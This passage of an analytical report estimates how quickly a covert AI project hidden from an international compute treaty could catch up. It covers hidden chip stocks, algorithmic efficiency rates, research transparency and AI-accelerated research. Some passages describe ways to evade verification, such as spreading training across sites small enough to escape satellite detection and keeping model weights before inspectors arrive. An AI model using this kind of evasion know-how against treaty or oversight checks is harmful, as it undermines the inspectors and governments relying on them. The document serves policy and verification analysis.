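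A working chip also loses value as it ages because, although it still does the same number of operations, the new chips available to everyone else improve. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses two rates of improvement in computation per dollar, 37% a year at present and 6% under a strict treaty. After three years, the old chips provide 39% as much computation per dollar as new ones at the first rate and 84% at the second.

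Put together, the terms give this sum for a project one year into an agreement that begins in 2029:

| Term | H100e | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden before the agreement | 500,000 | Plan A's covert branch; the group's interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| Diverted in the first year | 350,000 | Smuggling rate from 2025, with an invented 90% cut and invented production |
| Made in secret | 0 | Expert judgement that secret factories are infeasible for now |
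| Declared chips misused | 180,000 | An invented 1% of China's declared stock |
| Failures in the first year | −100,000 | An assumed five-year life, applied to the original stock |
| Total | 930,000 | |

The additions nearly double the hidden stock within a year, and they rest on the weakest evidence. If the treaty's controls on new and declared chips work perfectly, the total falls to 400,000. If the covert project starts with the AI Futures Project's median, the total is 1.73 million after the same additions and a 20% loss.

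### From chips to operations

As before, take 10^15 operations a second per H100e and 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a real run achieves). In six months, or about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, the covert branch's chips would perform

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^27 operations.

The median stock of 1.5 million would perform about 9 × 10^27 operations in the same time. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100e by its 8-bit speed of 1,979 × 10^12 operations a second, so a project that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could do up to twice as much. Utilisation matters as much. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could perform 10^27 operations in two years, but this relies on generous assumptions about how steadily they run. At 40% utilisation, the same job needs about 40,000.

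A run of 3 × 10^27 operations would be about six times the size of the largest runs with public estimates in 2025, which used around 5 × 10^26. The usual public estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is about 2 × 10^25. Developers now rarely disclose these figures, so larger runs have probably gone unreported. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban all training above 10^27 operations, a limit the covert project could exceed in two months.

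According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the computation used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate from 5 × 10^26 in mid-2025, they would reach about 7 × 10^28 by the start of 2029, more than 20 times what the covert project could do in six months.

The single run also uses every chip for the whole six months, leaving none for experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If the covert project gave a quarter of its chips to the final run, it would take two years. The project could therefore comfortably train one big model, but it would struggle to run the many experiments needed to improve the next one.

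### Chips without power or networks

Chips add computing power only when they are running. Even in the open market, where buyers don't need to hide their chips, 20–40% of those sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If the same share of a covert stock of 500,000 chips were idle, 300,000 to 400,000 would be in use.

A covert project with 500,000 H100e would need about 550 megawatts of electricity, and one with 1.5 million would need more than 1.6 gigawatts. These estimates assume 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, based on OpenAI's reported capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100e. Adding up only the chips' rated power gives roughly half the true figure, since servers and cooling use the rest. Newer chips need less power for the same computing. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which performance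 per watt rises 1.6-fold a year, and three years of that would cut 550 megawatts to about 130. A project built on old smuggled chips would not get this reduction.

Networking is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Developers usually put all the chips for a training run in one place because the chips exchange data constantly. Building on earlier work by Rahman, Parshall simulated runs in which separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and combine the results at intervals. Splitting a run this way adds little to the computation required unless there are many groups with little memory and slow connections. Satellites begin to miss data centres below about 10,000 H100e, and splitting a run across fifty sites of that size would probably lose little efficiency. Spreading the same stock over more than 31,000 sites of 16 H100e would be much less efficient for a large model. Small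 experiments would be barely affected, because each can run at a single site.

### A share of what?

The 500,000 H100e in Plan A's covert branch are only 0.25% of the world's compute, but they are about as much as OpenAI had available for research, on average, in 2025. Most of the world's chips do other work, such as answering users' questions and choosing what people see on social media. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the chips then running. OpenAI's total grew from about 390,000 to 1.7 million H100e during the year, and about half of its compute went to serving its products, which left an average of around 450,000 for research.

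A covert project with 500,000 H100e and no customers would therefore have about as much research compute as OpenAI had in 2025. One reader of the AI Futures Project's posts raised a related objection. He assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which would give the covert project's median stock the raw arithmetic of at least 1.5 million brains, and he doubted that this was too little to invent something dangerous. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and hardware that matches a brain's arithmetic does not necessarily match its thinking. Still, he is right that a tiny share of world compute can be large in absolute terms.

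The covert project's speed relative to the reference programme depends on how many chips that programme uses for research. The AI Futures Project assumes that about half of the 200 million H100e in 2029 go to AI research and development, which gives the covert project 0.5% of the research total. That total includes chips at rival laboratories that repeat one another's work. A single leading developer with 15% of the world's compute, half of it for research, would have 15 million H100e for research, and the covert project would have about 3% as much. The choice of reference programme therefore changes the ratio more than sixfold for the same number of hidden chips.

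## Estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency

A covert project with 500,000 H100e can double its effective compute by acquiring another 500,000, or by finding methods that need half the computation. Inspectors might notice the extra chips, but better methods are harder to detect because they may exist only in a few files and a few researchers' heads.

### How researchers measure efficiency

They choose a fixed score on a test and track how much computation developers need to reach it. When efficiency grows by a steady factor g each year,

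effective compute = physical compute × g^t,

where t is the number of years since the baseline. A covert project with 500,000 H100e could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in six months. If its methods are two years ahead of the baseline and g is 3, that run is worth 9 × 3 × 10^27 = 2.7 × 10^28 operations with the old methods. If g is 10, it is worth 3 × 10^29.

### The measured rates

The usual figure, a threefold gain each year, goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. A model's error falls as it gets more adjustable numbers (N) and more training data (D), roughly as

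error = A / N^α + B / D^β.

Ho and colleagues let each unit of N and D count for more every year and fitted the annual increase to the data. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They roughly extrapolated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. But no comparison in their data shows a gain that large, and they warned that the result is not compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones.

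Their data cover only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *post-training*, developers then teach it to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that individual post-training methods have usually improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and that the early reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to about 10 times more. Reasoning models also use more computation for every answer, which is a disadvantage for a project that is short of chips.

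Newer estimates include some of these gains and are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale by linking tests of different difficulty, and its main method gives a sixfold gain each year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) considered only the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The median gain across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his judgement was about 60-fold.

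A critic replied that the method seemed unreliable because its results for single levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. Scher accepted that the exact number was uncertain and put his overall estimate at 20-fold. As a check, he pointed out that the developer of the Qwen models cut training computation about tenfold in seven and a half months and got better results.

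| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3× (1.5–64×, after a later update of the data) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks on one scale, mostly pre-training | 6× (2–50×) |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 20× (2–200×) |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess, with post-training | 10× (2–50×) |

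Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times per year for gains in algorithmic efficiency compounds to 4 to 2,500 times after two years, so the high end is more than 600 times the low end. The AI Futures Project's interval for hidden chips spans only a factor of 14.

Scher's rate is higher partly because he measures *catch-up*, the decline in the computation needed to match a result somebody has already achieved. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, and estimates usually leave out the computation used to make the leader's model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance with 3% of the training computation, but only because the earlier model existed. A covert project could improve at roughly the catch-up rate while it is behind models it can use. Once it passes them, it has no stronger model to learn from, so the slower frontier rate applies.

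### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models without certain modern components and measured how much more computation the models needed. Together, all the components they tested, including the transformer, reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

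They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, it reaches 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data contributes another 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole gain since 2012 might be only 20-fold.

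Training runs of 10^27 operations are far above the sizes at which the transformer improves efficiency, so a covert project at that scale gets the full benefit of the large-scale methods already known. It may miss out on further gains, because part of the measured gain in efficiency came from using the same few inventions at ever larger scale. A project with a fixed stock of chips gets no further gains of that kind.

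By a rough calculation, the 3,360-fold gain shrinks to about 9.5-fold without the transformer. If all of that came between 2017 and 2023, efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year. A project of fixed size might expect that rate in a period without a new architecture.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, got a similar figure by a different method. They paired each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public dataset, and trained models using up to 10^19 FLOP, about seven hours' work for one H100. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year. The two figures agree partly by luck, because Gundlach and colleagues leave out most improvements in data. Neither figure includes post-training, and Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement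 learning, a form of post-training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

There are good reasons to think 1.5 is too low. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and that models have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. It also compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that took about the same computation to train but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain a year. Holding computation constant makes this comparison closer to a covert project's situation than most, although the newer model benefited from five years of research on much larger machines. For a project with a fixed stock, a range of 1.5 to 5 seems more defensible than Epoch AI's 10, though the project would probably need outside help to reach the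 upper half.

### Where a covert project gets its methods

A cheater begins with everything its researchers knew when the agreement started. For a country at the frontier, this is nearly the whole state of the art. A Chinese project seven months behind would start with efficiency below the frontier by a factor of 1.9 if the entire gap were due to efficiency and g were 3, or by a factor of 3.8 if g were 10. Some of what a cheater starts with is hard to move, because data and training environments may be much bulkier than a description of an architecture, and the project has to recruit the people who have much of the skill. But a government planning to cheat can buy or copy data in advance, when it is still legal.

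New methods may reach the covert project through *diffusion*, from publications, spies or researchers who change jobs. If the treaty stops research on the compliant side, there is little to copy. If it lets research continue at a regulated pace, the project can benefit from the work of thousands of people it doesn't employ. But methods that help only at very large scale will be less useful to it than to the laboratory that developed them.

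The project's own discoveries are harder to predict, because researchers disagree about how much compute discovery needs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the fact that compute and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so progress is proportional to growth in compute. Taken literally, this means a project whose compute stock never grew would stop improving. That conclusion is too strong to draw from a period when compute and task length grew together, and they describe their additional experimental evidence as limited.

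Barnett (2025) is more pessimistic about compute limits. He catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. He concluded that caps on compute alone, even as strict as eight H100s, are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Compute would hardly constrain algorithmic research in a covert project with 500,000 H100s.

The two results are easier to reconcile when innovations are weighted by their value. Many may take little compute to find, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to a couple of them, whose advantage is modest in small trials. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A covert project with 3% of a leading developer's research compute can find plenty of small improvements, but it would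 have more trouble telling which of them will matter in a large run.

Gains from these sources also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 21.7-fold saving by multiplying the savings from separate components, but the components together saved only 7.9-fold. A covert project gains nothing extra by independently discovering something it could have read in a journal.

### Should frontier research be public?

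Plan A would allow AI research to continue under joint American and Chinese regulation, with nearly all of it made public. Its supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, calls this "total research transparency". Companies would publish their algorithms, code and documentation, and outsiders could buy time in the research data centres to run their own experiments. Model weights and much of the training data would stay inside. To protect them, the operators would limit data leaving the centres to about one megabyte a second. That limit would do little to keep a new method secret, because a method may take only a few pages to describe.

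The authors compare this with two more secretive arrangements and give very rough estimates of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak from each:

| Arrangement | What leaves the research centres | Share leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all methods, immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and researchers who go home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Model weights, sent only to the centres that run them; staff stay inside | 14% |

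They say they are not security experts and invite better estimates. Even so, the middle row suggests that redacting reports achieves fairly little if researchers can memorise the methods and leave with them.

The case for openness is partly that it helps verification. To hide a forbidden run in a declared centre, a government would have to fool everyone who might analyse the logs, including competitors, instead of a small team of overworked inspectors. Companies would also have less reason to race for new algorithms if their rivals would get them immediately. In the central test, publication shortens the time to lead for a hidden site. It should also shorten the detection latency for cheating at a declared centre, but it does much less to expose a hidden one.

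The authors' main reason, though, is that they think regulators will make better decisions if outside scientists can check the evidence. They worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. A writer for Planned Obsolescence who works at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, agrees from experience. Her team had to decide in advance which questions to ask AI companies, and could not ask them to describe their training in detail. She admits that full transparency would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China.

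Plan A proposes that governments hold back the discovery of new algorithms and get most further progress from more compute, to limit what cheats can learn. Chips also leak, as the smuggling figures show, but copying a chip costs money. Where new methods are necessary, Plan A favours kinds that are hard to transfer, such as huge collections of training environments.

Slowing algorithmic progress can matter more than keeping it secret, as a calculation with invented growth rates shows. Suppose the leaked share is a share of the logarithm of the gain. If regulators hold public progress to 1.5-fold a year, the total gain after three years is 3.4-fold, and a 67% leak gives the covert project a 2.3-fold gain. If progress instead runs at 10-fold a year behind strict security, the total gain is 1,000-fold, and a 14% leak gives the project a 2.6-fold gain. The argument fails if regulators cannot hold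 progress down, which nobody has tried to do. A covert project can also pursue the methods that the treaty bans.

One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario wanted the reverse policy. Governments would allow only researchers with security clearances to work on advanced methods, and would punish anyone who shared those methods. The United States and China would place officials in each other's laboratories. The participant cited US restrictions on military radar technology since the Second World War.

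Another participant objected that both governments would then know any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Someone who helped write the scenario added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to such limits if the political will appeared. This secrecy might keep methods from private groups, but it does little to stop a government with its own people inside the system from cheating, which is the most important case here.

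Another proposal in the same discussion would cut the supply of compute but let algorithms advance. Its proponent thought that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. That is plausible if Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress slows along with compute. If Barnett is right, public methods will keep improving, and each improvement will make chips hidden before the cuts more valuable. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the effective compute of a hidden stock would grow 243-fold in five years with no added chips. The cut in supply would have to slow algorithmic discovery a great deal to offset that growth.

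### A discovery that needs little hardware

The analysis so far assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves fairly steadily. Someone might instead find a learning method so efficient that a few hundred or a few thousand chips could train a dangerous system. Counting hidden chips would then be of little use, and a covert project might need only weeks or months.

The participant who wanted to restrict publication thought such a discovery was likely if researchers can communicate freely, and quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes in support. Byrnes believes that progress towards human-level AI depends mainly on people who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and that once someone has the decisive idea, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence. The earlier comparison with the human brain gives this view some support, because if one H100 really matches a brain's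 raw arithmetic, AI still lacks the right method.

Another participant replied that a small laboratory is unlikely to find such a method because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The figure matches the 88% of Gundlach and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because it describes how one family of methods improved up to 2023, and a new kind of learning might scale differently. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that progress comes in rare jumps and may depend on new architectures. Epoch AI's simpler argument against the breakthrough is that if large savings at a given scale were easy to find, somebody would probably have found them already. That argument is somewhat weaker if AI systems take over the search.

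Past data can't settle the probability of such a breakthrough, since one has never happened. It is better to treat it as a separate branch of the estimate than to raise g a little, which would make the ordinary case slightly faster and hide the danger. If the chance were 2% a year (an invented figure), it would be nearly 10% over five years, and in those cases the time to lead would fall sharply. The effect also depends on whether the discovery is published. A public discovery would reach both sides, but only the cheater would be free to use it at once. A secret discovery could give the covert project the kind of sudden jump that Christiano thought might be decisive.

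### Errors to avoid

The most common mistake is to apply a frontier trend to a project that is short of compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, 500,000 H100e are equivalent to 500 million after three years, compared with 1.7 million if it improves 1.5-fold a year. The higher rate comes from laboratories that added chips, bought data on a huge scale and learned from each other's models, and a covert project can do little of this.

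Estimated efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each word. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. An analyst who multiplies the strength of a modern model by the 63% rate would therefore overestimate progress.

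An estimate can also easily count one gain twice, as better efficiency and as faster research. Suppose AI assistants double the speed at which a laboratory finds new methods, which raises its measured efficiency gain from 3-fold to 9-fold a year. The 9-fold rate already includes the doubling, so doubling research speed again would wrongly give 81-fold. To avoid this, the estimate should start from a rate measured before the assistants made much difference, then add their effect once.

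## Estimate how much AI speeds up the research

For a project with a fixed stock of chips, the plausible range of efficiency gains is 1.5 to 5 times a year, but that range reflects a period when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do part of it, and as they improve, they get better at helping to build their successors. This feedback loop, known as *recursive self-improvement*, could matter a great deal to a covert project, which can't easily buy chips or hire scientists without attracting attention but can run as many copies of an AI system that does research well as its chips allow.

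### The speed law

Most current models of the loop come down to a version of one equation:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^e

More capable AI raises research productivity because it does more and better research on the same chips. The exponent e, the *research elasticity*, determines how much research speeds up as its computing power grows. If e is 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research (4^0.5 = 2), and cutting compute to a hundredth cuts the pace to a tenth. If e is 1, the pace is proportional to compute.

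The covert project in Plan A's cheating branch, with 500,000 H100e, has about one-thirtieth of a single leading developer's research compute, or one two-hundredth of the world's. Its pace relative to each, at the same level of capability, would be:

| Research elasticity | Compared with one leading developer | Compared with all AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 2.5% |
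| 1 | 3% | 0.5% |

The usual value of 0.5 is an assumption. Cotra (2026) uses it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* because it is the simplest way to treat researchers' labour and computing power as similarly important. Barnett's finding that many innovations took little compute to develop suggests a lower value, but the close historical link between compute and progress that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker rely on suggests a higher one.

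### When progress accelerates without more chips

Better AI raises research productivity, but researchers also use up the easy ideas, so each further gain takes more work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both effects in one formula:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, θ is a constant, and F is research effort, which combines labour with computing power for experiments. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

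Suppose an AI can fully replace a human researcher. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. If labour and experiments matter equally and nobody duplicates work, doubling labour without adding experiments multiplies research effort by √2, or about 1.41. Progress therefore accelerates if the next doubling of efficiency takes less than 1.41 times as much effort as the last, and slows down if it takes more. In general, progress accelerates if φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of experiments in research effort.

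In an invented example, if the first doubling took six months and the pace stayed constant, ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000-fold) would take 60 months.

| Extra effort needed for each new doubling | Effort gained from twice as many AI researchers | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.41× | 79 months |
| 1.3× | 1.41× | 42 months |
| 1.3× | 2× (experiments are no constraint) | 17 months |

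These are modest changes in the assumptions, and they move the result from under a year and a half to more than six years.

The last row requires that labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's condition then relaxes to φ + λ > 1. They cite earlier work by Erdil and colleagues, which found on mixed evidence that this condition could hold. If labour can't replace experiments, the fixed supply of compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates only if φ is above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

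### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If a company can use compute in place of people, it should respond by buying much more compute per employee. They measured this response by the *elasticity of substitution*, which is above 1 when two inputs can replace each other fairly easily and near 0 when more of one is useless without more of the other.

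Whitfill and Wu got 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes. But experiments may have to grow as the leading models grow. When they counted experiments near the size of the current best model instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

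Both estimates use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the inputs are guesses. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and experiments. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. The data don't justify favoring either estimate.

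There is a case for a bottleneck even without this regression. Many ideas that work in small trials fail in large runs, so no amount of thinking can replace testing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including data, compute for training, and the parts of research that AI can't yet do. If people must still do 10% of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the other 90%.

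The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose them well and learn more from small ones. Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Anthropic's model Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025, and 64% by April 2026. This is progress in judgement, though choosing one step well is easier than running a research programme.

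### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated how automated it was. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

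Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and the share of work AI leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI finished its 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because its tasks take time and people have to check the results.

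The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

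*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), uses these figures to estimate that AI speeds up the research by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of the acceleration gives about the same number: 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72. Replacing 1.9 with 1.1 gives about 1.1, and replacing it with 2.9 gives about 2.5.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The American think tank IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Unreleased models may explain the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos,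 followed by progress at the old rate, but that this pattern no longer fits once the internal models are included.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

To speed up overall progress by 1.7 or 2 times, AI has to speed up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more a doubling would take. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress. She assumes 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, she puts the increase needed today at perhaps 10 times.

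This agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a trial in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

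Counts of code also overstate the gain in research. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's job and AI did nothing for the other half, the same simple model gives √8, or 2.8 times, the research labour. AI also tends to write longer code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much when they could use AI, and dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 before taking the square root reduces the gain in labour to about 2.1 times. Labour is in turn only half of what discovery needs, so discovery speeds up by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7.

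The remaining code may also be worth less per line, since people build things they would once have skipped when code takes little effort to write. But output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level within about half a year, when AI was already writing most of the code, so a change in style can't explain most of that rise. The calculation also leaves out any help from AI with reading, planning and analysis. METR's main estimate avoids the problem because it uses the models' test scores, although those come mostly from tasks with clear answers.

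*Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this as roughly the point where a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones. Its simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Among runs of its full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date is February 2027. It also includes a toy model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in around a year if software progress can sustain itself without more chips.

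The close agreement between these dates is weaker support than it seems, because several of the methods use the same evidence from one company. The full model has also predicted the present poorly. In August, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The December 2025 edition, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, had forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027, in significant part because it expected less acceleration before then. An estimate for a covert project should therefore use a wide range for the current speed-up, perhaps 1.1 to 2.5, and update it often.

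### What a covert project can do with AI researchers

A covert project starts with whatever AI researchers exist when the agreement begins, provided it has the models' weights. A state with leading laboratories on its territory can copy the weights before inspectors arrive. If the agreement ordered parties to delete their strongest models, a party that planned to cheat would keep a copy. A state that is behind could try theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the weights.

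A covert project that had Claude would still get less of a speed-up from it than Anthropic does. Anthropic can run many copies and still have chips left to test what they propose, while a covert project must divide a much smaller stock between these uses. If labour and experiments matter equally, an even split is best, so a project with 500,000 H100e would run AI researchers on 250,000 and experiments on the rest. But a project that gave 90% of its chips to one use would still go 60% as fast. Some chips may suit one use better than the other. China's H20s, for example, are relatively good at running finished models, so they could run the AI researchers while other chips do the training.

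Half the stock would perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in six months, enough for 500 trials of 3 × 10^24 each. That is plenty for comparing methods at modest scale. But a single trial of 3 × 10^27, the largest run the whole stock could complete in six months, would occupy half the stock for a year. If experiments are the bottleneck, the project's AI researchers would soon have more ideas than they could test. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A project with a small fraction of a leading developer's chips would presumably reach any such limit sooner.

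Automation also changes the research elasticity, e. A shortage of chips reduces only the number of experiments while people do the research, but it also reduces the number of researchers once AI does it. If researchers and experiments are weighted equally and no work is duplicated, e rises from 0.5 to 1, and the pace of a project with one-thirtieth of a leading developer's compute falls from 18% of the developer's to 3%. Even the 18% is generous, since it is correct only if the covert project has as many good scientists as the developer.

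Duplication favours the covert project. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes what economists call the stepping-on-toes effect, in which twice the research effort yields less than twice the progress. A developer with 30 times the compute loses more to this effect than a small project does. If 30 times the effort yields only √30 (about 5.5) times the progress, the elasticity is 0.5 even after full automation, and the covert project is back at 18%. The evidence so far doesn't show whether 0.5 or 1 is closer, so it makes sense to use the full range between them for a project whose research is mostly automated.

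### Why the starting date matters

*Remaining work* is the number of months the reference programme would have needed, from the start of the agreement, to reach the chosen capability. If progress is steady, signing the agreement a year later reduces remaining work by a year, which may be a small part of the total. If progress is accelerating, the last part takes few months even when most of the improvement is still to come.

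In the invented example where ten doublings take 17 months, the first takes six months, the second 3.9 and the third 2.5. An agreement signed at the start would leave 17 months of work, while one signed a year later would leave about five, even though more than seven of the ten doublings would still lie ahead. If every doubling took six months, the same delay would reduce the remaining work only from 60 months to 48.

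The covert project inherits this advantage because it starts with the same AI researchers. It has fewer chips, so it goes through each stage more slowly than the reference programme would, but it also speeds up as its AI improves. If it works at a constant fraction of the reference pace, such as 18%, cutting the remaining work by one month at the reference pace shortens the covert project's time to lead by more than five months.

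If a superhuman AI researcher would arrive during 2027 without a slowdown, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, an agreement that started in January 2027 would leave less than a year of remaining work to reach that point. An agreement that started in January 2026 would have left between one and two years. If an agreement is signed after research is fully automated, the leading party has already reached automation, so the estimate has to use a later end point, such as a lead of fixed length.

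One person who helped write the Plan A scenario is much more worried about covert projects if the agreement begins once AI can do all the coding than if it begins a year earlier, as in the scenario. The same person expects governments to be more willing to take such a large step later, when the effects of AI are more obvious. By then a cheater would also start with better AI researchers.

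## Combine the inputs into months

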